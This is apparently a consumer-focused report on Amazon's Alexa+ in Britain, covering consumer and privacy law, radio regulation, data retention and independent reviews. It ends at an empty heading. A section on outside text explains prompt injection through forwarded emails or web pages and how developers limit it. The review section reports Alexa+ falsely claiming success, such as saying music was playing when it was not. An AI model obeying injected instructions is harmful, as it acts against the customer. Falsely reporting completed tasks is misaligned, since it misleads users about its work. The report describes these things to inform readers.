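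Customers can also confirm a purchase long before it happens. In the UK, they can ask Alexa+ to track a product's price and buy it "the moment it drops". By the time the price falls, they may have forgotten the request or bought the same thing elsewhere. A price limit and an expiry date would make such requests safer.

Amazon has gone further with AI shopping in the US. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported in May that the company had merged Rufus, its shopping assistant, into Alexa+. US customers can use the combined assistant, Alexa for Shopping, without an Echo device or a Prime membership.

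If there is a problem with a purchase from another company, Amazon's UK help page *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* tells customers to contact that company directly. The company's details should be in the confirmation email, which goes to the address on the customer's Amazon account. People who rarely check that address could miss the first sign of a mistake.

Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, people in the UK who buy goods remotely can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. Someone who receives the wrong kitchen roll can send it back, whoever made the mistake. But the right does not cover food that spoils quickly, or hotel rooms, car hire and restaurant meals booked for specific dates, and it generally does not apply to flights. It would be little help with many of the things that Just Eat and eDreams ODIGEO sell.

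If Just Eat does arrive on Alexa+, the assistant could mishear "a naan" as "nine naan". The customer would have little reason to complain to the restaurant, which would have delivered the order it received. The mistake would be in Amazon's software, and someone who pays for Alexa+ might have a claim against Amazon under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill. The claim would be weak if Alexa+ had read back "nine naan" and the customer had said yes.

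The regulator's position is clearer when a business uses an AI agent to deal with its own customers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published ten days before the UK launch of Alexa+, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns businesses that they are responsible if an agent does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the CMA treats the agent's actions like those of an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

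Customers can ask Alexa+ whether a speaker on Amazon's site is waterproof. If it wrongly says yes, Amazon could not avoid responsibility by blaming the language model, even if Anthropic had supplied it. According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking consumer law, including by misleading customers.

Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* also lists the precautions that the guidance recommends: telling customers when they are dealing with an AI agent, designing the agent to respect their legal rights, monitoring it with regular human checks, and acting quickly when something goes wrong. Telling customers is easy for Amazon because an Echo owner knows that Alexa is software. Monitoring is harder because the conversations take place in people's homes.

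It is less clear how these principles apply when an agent buys from another company on a customer's behalf, as in the naan example. Alexa+ would be acting for the customer, but Amazon built it and might have a commercial agreement with the seller. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* reports that the CMA has so far concentrated on research and guidance, starting from the principle that consumer law applies whether or not a person makes the decision. The CMA also works on AI agents with the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications.

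### When text from outside becomes an instruction

UK customers can forward an email to Alexa+ or upload a document, then ask about it or have the dates added to their calendar. This exposes Alexa+ to prompt injection, a security problem that affects AI agents in general. A language model receives the customer's request and the contents of the email as text in the same prompt, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it should only read.

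Someone could send an email with a sentence addressed to Alexa+, asking it to change a booking or pass on information. If the model treats the sentence as a request from the customer, it may act on it. A web page could contain the same kind of text, possibly hidden from people, so an agent that operates websites is exposed too.

The damage depends on what the assistant can do. A chatbot without tools might only give a strange answer, while an assistant that can send emails and spend money could do real harm. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting which tools are available while the model reads outside text, and by requiring the customer to approve purchases and messages. Filters for harmful content are less useful because a polite request to move a dinner reservation looks harmless. Approval works only if the customer listens carefully to what Alexa+ reads out.

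### Rules for playing the radio

Playing a radio station has more detailed rules than booking a holiday, although it is a much simpler task. Voice assistants account for 18% of all radio listening in the UK, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the designation of Radio Selection Services* (2026), so broadcasters depend on Amazon, Google and Apple to reach a large part of their audience.

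The *Media Act 2024* lets the government designate widely used voice assistants as "radio selection services". When a user asks a designated assistant for a UK station's online stream, the company that runs the assistant:

- must play the station
- must use the stream that the station prefers
- can't insert adverts before or during the programme unless the station agrees
- can't charge the station for any of this

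Ofcom, the communications regulator, advises the government on which assistants to designate. It set the threshold for designation at 700,000 people in the UK who use an assistant to listen to online radio. Ofcom's *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025) recommended Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, which together account for about 95% of people who listen this way. Ofcom published its final report on 19 March 2026, the day Alexa+ reached the UK.

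In July, the government concluded that Alexa+ was an upgrade of the existing Alexa service rather than a new one that would need its own assessment, because the terms of use were the same, most customers would pay no separate fee, and existing skills and Routines still worked. It also cited Amazon's statement that 97% of the 600 million Alexa devices sold could support Alexa+, and reports that Amazon would upgrade most users automatically. Without this decision, Amazon could have argued that the rules no longer applied to a household once it switched to Alexa+.

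The government has since designated all three assistants, and Alexa's designation includes Alexa+. RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026) reported the designations on 13 November and gave April 2027 as the start of the protections. Amazon does not have to meet these requirements until then.

Ofcom is also preparing a code of practice on how to comply. It opened a consultation in September, and the final code still appears to be pending. RadioToday's *Ofcom proposes smart speaker rules for radio* (2026) reports that assistants would have to identify stations even from unclear requests, using information such as the listener's location and previous requests. For example, "Play Heart" could mean the British radio station or the American rock band. A language model with access to the listener's history should be able to work out that someone who plays the station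 every morning probably wants the station.

If a customer says "put something cheerful on" without naming a station, Alexa+ could choose a radio station, an Amazon Music playlist or a podcast. The duty to play a station begins when the user selects one, so it may not help broadcasters if people increasingly leave the choice to Alexa+. The Expert Reviews journalist who saw the UK demonstrations simply wanted Alexa to play BBC stations reliably on request, instead of saying "okay" and going silent.

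## What Alexa+ records and remembers about a household

Alexa+ needs some record of what a household usually listens to in order to interpret "Play Heart" as a request for the radio station. It also stores recordings of people's requests, models of their voices, facts they have asked it to remember, and any emails or documents they have shared.

The rules for all this in Britain take some effort to work out. The UK version of Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* doesn't mention Alexa+. The most detailed account of the new features is in the US version of *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, which is only a guide to what happens in Britain.

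| Data | Where Amazon processes it | How long Amazon keeps it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Cloud | Until the customer deletes them, or for 3 or 18 months; customers can also choose not to save them | Alexa Privacy in the Alexa app |
| Transcripts | Cloud | As long as the recordings, or 30 days if the customer doesn't save recordings | Alexa Privacy |
| Voice ID | Cloud | Up to 18 months or three years without use (Amazon gives both) | Alexa app |
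| Visual ID | On the Echo Show | Up to 18 months without use | Device settings or Alexa app |
| Notes that customers dictate | Cloud | No limit given | Alexa Privacy, but only to archive them |
| Inferred preferences | Cloud | No limit given | No separate control given |
| Shared emails, files and images | Cloud | Until the customer deletes them | Review Attachments, under Alexa Privacy |
| Contacts from a linked email account | Cloud | No limit given | Unlink the account (US instructions) |
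| Smart home history | Cloud | Until the customer deletes it, or for 3 or 18 months | Alexa Privacy |
| Ring camera footage | Cloud | Depends on the Ring plan and settings | Ring app |
| Purchases | Cloud | No limit given | Deleting voice recordings does not remove them |

### What the microphones pick up

When an Echo detects the wake word, it sends Amazon the request and a fraction of a second of sound from before the word. Amazon's servers then check the audio again and end the stream if they find no wake word. Despite this check, the name "Alex" or a voice on television can start a recording by mistake, and the customer can find and delete it in the app.

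Alexa+ may pick up more conversation not meant for it than the original Alexa because of Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. In the US, Amazon turns the mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, and acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else for a request. If a woman asks about the weather and then tells her husband about a medical appointment, the Echo could send both remarks to Amazon. Customers can turn the mode off in the settings or press a button on the speaker that cuts power to the microphones.

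Households that don't want Amazon to keep their recordings can choose "Don't save recordings". According to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings Automatically*, this can take up to 36 hours to work and also deletes any voice IDs on the account, so Alexa+ can no longer recognise family members by voice.

Amazon's UK instructions also include spoken commands such as "Alexa, delete everything I said today", but these may not work with Alexa+. According to Amazon's US help page *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, Alexa+ customers have to delete their history in the app or on the website rather than by voice. Anyone in Britain who tries a spoken command may want to check the app afterwards.

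Deleting a recording leaves other records in place, including orders, reminders and the actions Alexa took. Amazon's US privacy page, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, adds that the company may keep using systems it trained on a customer's data after deleting the data. Smart home records can also reveal a household's routine, such as roughly when a family goes to bed. Alexa may receive the new setting even when someone adjusts a smart thermostat by hand. Amazon's UK *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says that customers can have their smart home history deleted automatically, but that Amazon may keep general patterns, such as a thermostat usually being turned down at night.

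People at Amazon also review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of requests to correct the software's mistakes. Customers can opt out in the app. Amazon doesn't give the size of the sample, but if reviewers heard one in 100,000 of the UK's roughly 104 million daily interactions, they would hear about 1,000 a day. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* cites a 2019 Bloomberg report that some employees each listened to around 1,000 clips per shift.

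### The option that ended in March 2025

UK customers never had "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that let an Echo process speech itself so that the audio stayed in the home. Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon offered it only to Americans who used Alexa in English on an Echo Show 10, an Echo Show 15 or one version of the Echo Dot. Amazon says fewer than 0.03% of customers used it.

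Amazon said it ended the option because its new generative AI features need the cloud's computing power. It moved the affected customers to "Don't save recordings", which protects them less because Amazon still receives the audio and deletes it only after processing the request. British customers who want to keep their voices off Amazon's servers can turn off the microphones and type to Alexa+ in the app or a browser, but Amazon still receives the text.

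### How Alexa+ recognises voices and faces

Alexa+ can tell members of a household apart if they create a voice ID, a model of how each person sounds. Amazon stores these models in the cloud. On its UK privacy page, Amazon promises to delete a voice ID after three years without use, but its UK FAQ gives the period as 18 months. The US version also gives 18 months, so 18 months is probably the current rule.

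An Echo Show can also recognise faces. T3's *Alexa+ just upgraded one of my favourite Echo Show features* describes a screen that switches to a person's calendar and reminders as they approach. The software turns images of the person's face into a set of numbers, called a visual ID, and compares people in front of the camera with that ID. Amazon promises on its UK privacy page that the images and numbers stay on the device. Once the Echo Show recognises someone, it may request that person's reminders from Amazon's servers.

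The US FAQ does not repeat the promise about local storage, and it describes visual ID as working with "a supported service" as well as with devices. Amazon may have changed the system or only the wording. The UK text is older than the UK launch of Alexa+, so British customers may want to read the consent screen before they enrol.

T3's reviewer also describes people holding up a sick plant and asking Alexa+ what is wrong with it. Amazon probably processes those images in the cloud, where its large models run, as it already does when someone scans a barcode with an Echo Show.

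### How Alexa+ remembers that "mum is vegetarian"

The simplest way to add to Alexa+'s memory is to dictate a note. Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* explains that customers can store as many notes as they like, ask for them later and correct them. For example, someone can ask "What is my son's shoe size?" and then say "Change my son's shoe size to 7."

Alexa+ can also infer preferences that nobody asked it to store. If a customer mentions liking Thai food, it may remember this the next time they want a restaurant. In the US it also draws on orders, music and past conversations. Amazon told British customers at the launch that Alexa+ would learn their routines and the foods they avoid.

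Suppose a man says "remember that my mum is vegetarian" and asks a month later where to take her for her birthday. Alexa+ has to find the note, work out that it applies, and give it to the language model along with the request, so that the model can avoid suggesting a steakhouse. Amazon hasn't published how Alexa+ selects memories, but it probably uses a search like the one that retrieves news stories. If the search misses the note, the model will answer without taking her diet into account.

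Alexa+ can also apply the note to the wrong person. When the man's daughter asks for a recipe "for mum", she means his wife, who may love steak. Alexa+ can get this right only if it can identify who stored the note and who is asking. Voice IDs help, but they may not recognise a child who has a cold.

Inferred preferences are harder to check than dictated notes, because Amazon describes no list of them like the one for notes. If a visitor spends a weekend asking for country music, Alexa+ might infer that the household likes it. A joke about going vegan could affect recipe suggestions. The family could try correcting Alexa+ in conversation, but they would see only slightly odd recommendations, with no sign of the cause.

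Most such mistakes do little harm, but it would be unwise to rely on a stored note about an allergy. Mentioning the allergy in each request takes a few seconds and removes the risk that Alexa+ fails to retrieve the note.

### Who else can hear the memories

Anyone who uses a compatible device on the account can access dictated notes. A teenager could ask "What did I ask you to remember last week?" and hear about a surprise party or a parent's medical test.

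Emails and documents shared with Alexa+ raise the same problem. Amazon's *About Share with Alexa+* says the assistant refers to them "whenever someone asks questions" on the customer's devices, and does not limit this to the person who shared them. If someone uploads a redundancy letter to get a summary, the rest of the household might be able to ask about it.

Separate accounts would offer more privacy, but Alexa+ doesn't support switching between accounts on one device. One option Amazon suggests for families is registering all the Echos to a single account and creating a profile for each person. That makes the assistant easier to share, and puts everyone's notes in the same place.

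Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+* explains how UK customers can archive saved notes, but not how to delete them. Customers can delete files they have shared with Alexa+, but in the US Amazon may keep extracted text or a summary. If the same applies in the UK, Amazon could still hold the main points of a hospital letter after a customer deletes it.

### What UK law requires

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires a company to have a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Amazon can justify processing a question about the weather as necessary for its contract with the customer. Training a model on the recording is harder to justify that way, because Alexa can answer the question without doing so. Amazon would more likely need the customer's consent or a "legitimate interest". To rely on a legitimate interest, it would have to show that it has a proper purpose,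 that it needs the data, and that the customer's interests don't outweigh its own.

Stricter rules apply to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. They cover a voice ID, because its purpose is to tell one person from another, but they don't automatically cover an ordinary voice recording. A company normally needs explicit consent to use such data in a product like this. Amazon makes voice and visual IDs optional and lets people withdraw their consent.

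The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended these rules, and most of its data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Two changes matter for Alexa+. Designers of online services that children are likely to use must now consider children's particular needs. The maximum fine for breaking the privacy rules on cookies and similar technology also rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. The Act loosened the limits on important decisions made entirely by software, such as refusing a loan, but kept tighter ones for biometric and other sensitive data. This change has little effect on tasks such as suggesting restaurants.

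The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these laws, published its final guidance on smart devices on 11 June 2026, after a 12-week consultation the year before. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) lists informed consent, clear privacy information and tools for exercising data rights among the topics covered. Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026) confirms that the guidance covers smart speakers, and quotes the ICO's view that "genuine transparency is more than a privacy notice". The UK privacy page looks weak by that standard because it leaves out Alexa+ and contradicts the FAQ on voice IDs, although the ICO has not made a public finding against the service.

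The regulator has been more tentative about AI agents. In the ICO's *AI'll get that*, published in January 2026, its executive director William Malcolm said people need assurance that their information is secure before they trust software to pay for goods or book flights. He promised to monitor the technology through 2026. The accompanying report explores four possible futures for agents over the next two to five years. It is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* lists security among the report's concerns, because agents have broad access to people's accounts and act on their own. Alexa+ fits that description once a customer has linked a calendar, an email account and a payment card.

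### Guests who never agreed

In its *Alexa Terms of Use* (2025), Amazon asks the account holder to agree "on behalf of yourself and all other persons who use Alexa". A visitor who asks an Echo for the football score has probably never seen those terms. One person can't normally consent for another adult under data protection law, and Amazon can't rely on a contract with someone who never agreed to one.

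Amazon would probably have to rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis for processing guests' speech. The case for this is strong when Alexa+ answers a guest's question, since the guest chose to ask it and would expect Amazon to process it. The case is weaker for keeping the recording for years or training a model on it, and weaker still if the guest was only talking nearby when the Echo wrongly detected its wake word.

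Face recognition is the most difficult case because an Echo Show has to analyse the face of anyone in front of it, including visitors who have given no explicit consent, to check whether they have a visual ID. Processing the image locally and discarding it immediately would reduce the intrusion, but wouldn't settle whether the analysis is lawful.

Guests also have little practical control. Their recordings go into the history of the account holder, who can play them. A guest has the right to ask Amazon to provide a copy of a recording or delete it, but Amazon would struggle to find it without the host's help. The law exempts purely personal and household activities, so the host usually has no formal duties. A considerate host tells visitors about the speaker and mutes it if they object.

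### Children and their recordings

Children use kitchen speakers whether or not anyone has set up a profile for them. The ICO's Children's Code applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. It calls on those services to set privacy high by default, collect as little data as possible, and keep profiling off by default unless there is a compelling reason. Amazon's UK *Children's Privacy Notice* covers only children under 13 who use its services for children, so it does not apply to a 14-year-old who talks to the family Echo, although the Code does.

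Parents must enter a date of birth to create a child profile. According to Amazon's *How your Echo device can help you make the most out of family time*, the date determines what content the child can reach and which parental controls are available. Amazon promises not to show interest-based adverts on child profiles. It also requires a parent's permission before a child can use skills made for children.

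These protections depend on Alexa detecting that a child is speaking. On a shared Echo, it does this by voice ID, so parents have to let Amazon store a model of the child's voice. Amazon warns US customers that if recognition fails, the child gets the ordinary service without parental controls. Turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device is the safer choice for a child's bedroom. In the US, that setting also blocks voice purchases and limits calls mainly to the household and contacts a parent has approved.

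Amazon's record with children's data gives parents some reason for caution. In 2023, it agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US case over storing children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, as TechRepublic's *Do You Hear What I Hear?* recounts. American regulators also accused it of failing to delete data properly when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law. Its camera company Ring paid $5.8 million the same year, after an investigation found that employees and contractors had unrestricted access to customers' videos. Amazon now plans to let British customers search Ring footage with Alexa+.

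The Alexa settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with voice recordings that customers had asked it to delete. The Independent reports that Amazon overhauled Alexa's privacy settings after the penalty. It now removes US child profiles after 18 months without activity, unless the parent opts out. Amazon still uses US children's requests to train its models. The settlement did not apply in Britain, where Amazon's notice allows it to use children's information to "improve our products and services".

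### Advertising and the controls Amazon offers

Amazon says it designed Alexa+ to protect privacy and put customers in control. It points mainly to the privacy dashboard, where customers can listen to what Alexa heard, review shared files and change how long Amazon keeps recordings. Devices also show a light when they are sending speech. The controls are useful to someone who opens the app, but they leave most of the work of managing privacy to the account holder.

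Critics are more concerned about how Amazon uses the information it keeps. WashU, the news site of Washington University in St Louis, reported that Amazon and other technology companies have typically used voice commands to personalise adverts. Amazon gives US customers the example of someone who asks for recipe ideas and may then get adverts for cooking utensils. A commentator in The Independent argued that platforms like this generally benefit their owners most.

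The concern is stronger with Alexa+ because people tell it more than they would when setting a timer. Someone might ask it to plan a week of meals for a father newly diagnosed with diabetes, which reveals his health condition. Health data has the same special protection as biometric data, so Amazon would normally need explicit consent to target adverts with it. Amazon has not announced that it uses Alexa+ conversations this way.

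Amazon says it targets adverts using only information that "does not directly identify" the customer. Such information can still be personal data under UK law, for example a profile attached to an account number. UK customers can use "Manage Your Alexa Data" in the app to refuse the cookies Amazon uses for interest-based adverts on Alexa. They can use a separate setting to tell radio stations and skill developers not to target them, but Amazon leaves it to those companies to comply.

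Neither setting stops adverts or Alexa's own recommendations. A household that turns both settings off could still hear Alexa+ suggest a product because of a purchase from last month.

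## How well Alexa+ works in tests and daily use

Few independent testers have reported on using Alexa+ in British homes. The fullest account is T3's *I've been using Alexa+ for two weeks*, which Wilmot wrote in spring 2026 after using the service on a newer Echo Show model.

Wilmot asked questions that the original Alexa would have been unable to answer, such as whether sweet peas planted too early would grow leggy, and how to cheer up a partner who supports Tottenham. Alexa+ answered in surprising detail, and she struggled to find a question it couldn't answer. She doesn't mention checking the answers, so her trial is better evidence that Alexa+ will attempt loosely worded questions than that it will answer them correctly.

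She also used it to plan her sister's hen do, asking it to find well-rated caterers in Suffolk, check whether they were free on a particular date and help write an invitation. The results impressed her, though she does not report booking anyone. Her main complaint was that Alexa+ gave long answers when she wanted short ones, in a tone too enthusiastic for early mornings. She told it to be briefer and calmer, and it adjusted.

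Wilmot gave no response times and did not discuss timers, lamps or heating. Short commands for such tasks probably make up most of Alexa's use in Britain, so her trial leaves out much of what an Echo owner would want to know. Pratt's *The complete guide to Alexa and Alexa+*, published by the consumer organisation Which?, dates from 2018 but now covers the new assistant. It describes features and prices but includes no tests.

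Other British first impressions come from Amazon's launch events. GB News' *We were one of the first to test Alexa+ in the UK* describes trying complex questions in demo rooms that Amazon had set up like parts of a house. Similar demonstrations impressed Stuff. Amazon chose the devices and connected everything in advance, so these events can show what Alexa+ can do but not how often it fails in a home with an old router or badly named devices.

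### Home trials in other countries

More detailed trials come from the US and Germany. Del Rey's *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (2025) gives his first impressions during the American trial period. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* describes a family's experience later that year. In summer 2026, the American technology reviewer David Pogue tried a long list of tasks for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. The most recent account is mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* ("I tested Alexa+ and switched it off again in exasperation after a week", 2026).

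| Tester | Country and date | Device | Extent of use | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rey | US, July 2025 | 8-inch Echo Show | A few weeks | "Pretty good" |
| Consumer Reports | US, from October 2025 | Echo Show 15, first generation | Several weeks | Much better than the original, with glitches |
| T3 | UK, spring 2026 | A newer Echo Show | Two weeks | Impressed, but replies too long |
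| Pogue | US, summer 2026 | 11-inch Echo Show | 135 tasks | About half done correctly |
| mobiFlip | Germany, November 2026 | New device, model not given | One week | Went back to the original |

Pogue's result is the closest thing to a score, but it doesn't mean that Alexa+ fails at half of what people normally ask. He took many of his tasks from Amazon's own list of more than 50 things to try, so he tested new and unusual features far more heavily than a household would. A single fault could also make several tasks fail. Amazon told him that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having", but said it had started fixing several of the bugs he reported. His score is still a fair measure of how well Alexa+ matches Amazon's marketing, since Amazon had advertised many of the features that failed.

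The two tests from 2025 used an earlier version of Alexa+. Amazon has since added services and, according to its leaked documents, moved requests from Claude to its own cheaper models. The later version may therefore be better at some tasks and worse at others.

### Understanding loose and hesitant speech

Reviewers agree most about how well Alexa+ understands ordinary speech. The original Alexa regularly misunderstood the Consumer Reports tester's five-year-old son because of his pauses, repeated words and "ums". Alexa+ understood him almost every time and used pictures and videos to answer questions such as how people make aeroplanes. This is only one American child's experience, but adults often hesitate when they speak too.

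Alexa+ also coped with vague requests. The tester could ask for "the light over the sink" without using the lamp's exact name, and Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan when told the bathroom was damp. He could also give several commands in one sentence. An American user quoted in TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology* followed a pancake recipe by asking short questions such as "How many eggs?" while cooking.

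A few months earlier, in July 2025, Del Rey had to repeat the wake word several times because Alexa+ treated a normal pause as the end of the conversation. The software may have improved since then, or the difference may only be due to a different speaker and room.

Alexa+ can misunderstand even specific requests. When mobiFlip's reviewer, Martin Thalberg, named a lamp and the brightness he wanted, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. A brightness of 20 could be mistaken for a temperature, which may explain the error, but he doesn't give his exact words. Alexa+ also mixed up his rooms and device groups, or stopped recognising them.

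### How long people wait

The longest reported delays are from the US in autumn 2025. Siegler quotes a review on the technology site The Verge, which found that some requests took up to 15 seconds and that a weather forecast or a song could take more than 10. Amazon allows only a couple of seconds for acknowledging a request.

The Verge's reviewer found that Alexa+ controlled lights and thermostats fast enough, and guessed that this was because the devices connected locally through Matter, a standard for smart home devices. But PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints that Alexa+ took four to five seconds to switch on lights that the original Alexa had switched on at once. A local connection may explain part of the difference, but it speeds up only the last step, because Amazon's data centres still have to interpret the request first.

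A five-second delay is long enough to make people think the Echo hasn't heard them, so they repeat the command. This is harmless when they're turning on a lamp, but a second "skip this song" could skip the song they wanted.

European tests suggest that speed was still a problem in 2026. In June, *Alexa+ alla prova* (Moauro, 2026) called it the weak point of the Italian trial version, particularly when a request needed more reasoning. In November, Thalberg wrote that even simple lighting commands seemed to take forever. Neither gives measured times, so it is impossible to say whether the delays were shorter than the American ones a year earlier.

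Amazon's answer is partly to recommend a newer Echo. Notebookcheck's June test, *Alexa+, the Liar?* (2026), reports the company's claim that its latest devices should help because it optimised them for Alexa+. Some readers agreed in the comments, though the new models cost considerably more. But Pogue had most of his trouble on an Echo Show 11, which Amazon designed for Alexa+, while the Consumer Reports tester was much happier with a four-year-old Echo Show.

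### Facts, and false reports of success

Alexa+ was strong on general knowledge questions, even in Pogue's test, where it found him a suitable train to New York and gave the correct number of cases in a disease outbreak. Consumer Reports considered it about as good as ChatGPT or Gemini for general knowledge, but found that it gave the wrong day for a snowstorm.

Some of the errors should have been easy to avoid. Alexa+ told Pogue that a laptop cost $639 while showing an Amazon page that listed it at $696. It also credited the actor Ryan Gosling with four productions he wasn't in, including *Mamma Mia*. When Pogue asked how to see a history of his commands, it directed him to buttons that didn't exist in the Alexa app. Customers looking for their stored recordings would do better to follow Amazon's help pages than to ask the assistant.

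Futurism reports that Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's AI team, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that hallucinations had to be "close to zero" before release. Nobody outside Amazon has measured how common they are, but one reviewer found several in a single set of tests months after the full American release, so it seems unlikely that Amazon has met Prasad's standard.

Alexa+ can also say it has done something when it hasn't. In July 2025 it told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. A year later it told Pogue that it had made a new playlist of opening numbers from Broadway musicals, then played the finale of one. It did not tell him that the playlist feature worked only with Amazon Music. It also had trouble playing a particular song because it wrongly treated his Spotify account as a free one, which took him hours to discover.

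A false report of success can do more harm than a refusal. If Alexa+ wrongly reports that it has set an alarm, the customer may oversleep, whereas a customer who knows that it can't set one will use a phone.

Reviewers disagree about whether Alexa+ is better without the original Alexa's refusals. Wilmot was delighted that it no longer gave up on her questions. Thalberg preferred hearing the original say it didn't know how to help over having Alexa+ misinterpret simple commands. Both reactions make sense, because a rough answer is usually better than none when the question is about sweet peas, but not when the assistant has to guess which appliance to turn on.

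### Why lights and timers can get worse

Reviewers have repeatedly complained since the first American tests that Alexa+ fails at basic commands. According to 9to5Mac's summary of his 2025 review in The New York Times, Kevin Roose praised the more fluent conversation but found that basic commands failed and some features were missing, and he could not yet recommend Alexa+. When The Verge's reviewer said "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes", the original Alexa did it, but Alexa+ replied that it needed to create a Routine.

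Pratt says Alexa+ has all the functions of the standard assistant, but these cases suggest that some work differently, at least in the US. One American user quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* also complained that Alexa+ could not read Kindle books aloud.

This is mainly because the original Alexa matched requests to fixed intents, which worked predictably for commands such as turning on a lamp but failed for most unexpected questions. The language model in Alexa+ can handle a remark like "it's damp in here", but it takes longer and can make mistakes at several points. Even when a smaller model could handle a request, the system first has to recognise that the request is simple.

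An invented example shows how this could make a better assistant more annoying. Suppose a household makes 100 simple requests and five hard ones a week:

| | Original Alexa | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests that succeed | 99% | 95% |
| Hard requests that succeed | 20% | 80% |
| Simple requests that fail each week | 1 | 5 |
| Hard requests that fail each week | 4 | 1 |
| All failures each week | 5 | 6 |

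In this example, Alexa+ is four times as likely to succeed at a hard request, but the household has more failures overall. Most of them now involve things that used to work, which people resent. A household that asks 20 hard questions a week would have nine failures instead of 17, so whether Alexa+ is an improvement could depend on how many hard requests a family makes.

Some failures seem to come from the connections between Alexa and other companies' devices rather than from the language model. Pogue's Echo could read the temperature from his thermostats but not change it, and the Alexa app identified one of his speakers as a lamp. Consumer Reports waited weeks for Alexa+ to recognise a motorised curtain that its tester had already added to the app.

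9to5Mac reports that a writer at The Verge switched to Siri and Apple's Reminders after years of keeping her shopping lists with Alexa. She blamed both Alexa+ and a redesign that centred the Alexa app on the new assistant.

Some users think home control has improved. TechRadar found that satisfied American customers often mentioned it, and that they liked giving several commands at once and describing Routines aloud. Consumer Reports asked Alexa+ to turn on the garden lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and it created a Routine that was active between 10pm and 6am. Alexa+ could be better at setting up Routines, which is hard but rarely needed, and still be worse at easy daily requests such as switching on a lamp.

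### Tasks with several steps

Alexa+ performed best with calendars. It easily added an event on the first and third Tuesdays of every month to the Consumer Reports tester's calendar. Pogue, who criticised almost everything else, called the calendar functions "rock-solid" and moved a board meeting to another day by voice.

Alexa+ could book restaurants that used a supported service. Consumer Reports used it to find and book an Italian restaurant through OpenTable. In July 2025, Alexa+ could not book the sushi restaurant Del Rey wanted, which used another system, so it gave him a phone number. The same limitation now applies in the UK, where OpenTable is the only booking service Amazon has confirmed.

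Ride bookings were less consistent. Del Rey in July 2025 and Pogue in summer 2026 both ordered an Uber without trouble. In a Consumer Reports test between those dates, Alexa+ got both the pick-up address and the destination wrong, although it had the tester's correct home address and stated it when he asked. Three attempts in three homes are too few to establish a success rate.

When Pogue tried to order Thai food from a restaurant on two delivery services, Alexa+ kept asking which service he wanted, even after he had told it several times. He also asked for help finding an urgent plumber, and the screen offered four possible answers, including "ASAP". He said "ASAP", but Alexa+ heard "Hey Shaq". It would probably have avoided this error if it had listened only for the four answers on the screen.

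In 2025, after three months of use, Tom's Guide was otherwise favourable about Alexa+ but called its most ambitious autonomous features "half-baked" and suggested that they might be ready by early 2026. Pogue's results suggest that many were not ready by then. On several days he asked Alexa+ to make a podcast episode, another feature on Amazon's list, but he never got one.

Even when Alexa+ completes a task, using it isn't always worth the effort. Del Rey found the cheapest tickets for a football match after talking to Alexa+ for four minutes, but wondered whether his phone would have been quicker. Voice has a clearer advantage when someone's hands are busy, as with the pancake recipe.

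### What Amazon's usage figures leave out

Amazon's own account is much more positive. It has reported that customers play 25% more music with Alexa+ and use it 50% more to control their homes. Panos Panay told Del Rey in July 2025 that feedback from the American trial was "overwhelmingly positive".

The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. An increase of 50% could mean going from two lamp commands a day to three, or from 20 to 30. Amazon has not published how many customers the figures cover or how it selected them. Its similar home control figure from July covered only the first month after an upgrade. It is also unclear whether Amazon measures music use in requests or hours of listening.

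A rise in commands may not mean that Alexa+ works better. If someone adjusts the lights ten times a day and Alexa+ needs a second attempt five times, that person gives 15 commands instead of ten, 50% more, and has a worse experience. Amazon may count only completed actions, which would avoid this problem, but it has not said so.

The average can also rise because unhappy people leave. If 80 customers make 12 requests a day and 20 make two, the average is ten. If the 20 light users then go back to the original Alexa and nobody else changes their habits, the average among those who remain is 12, an apparent 20% rise in usage although nobody is talking to Alexa more. Comparing the same customers before and after the upgrade, including those who left, would give a fairer result.

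Self-selection will probably make the British results look better than they should, too, since Amazon sent its invitations to what Engadget called "willing participants". People who use an old speaker only for the radio and as an egg timer are less likely to be in the trial, and have less to gain from it.

Amazon could show how well Alexa+ works by publishing how often requests succeed on the first try, how long responses typically take and what share of customers switch back to the original Alexa.

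### Automatic upgrades and how to go back

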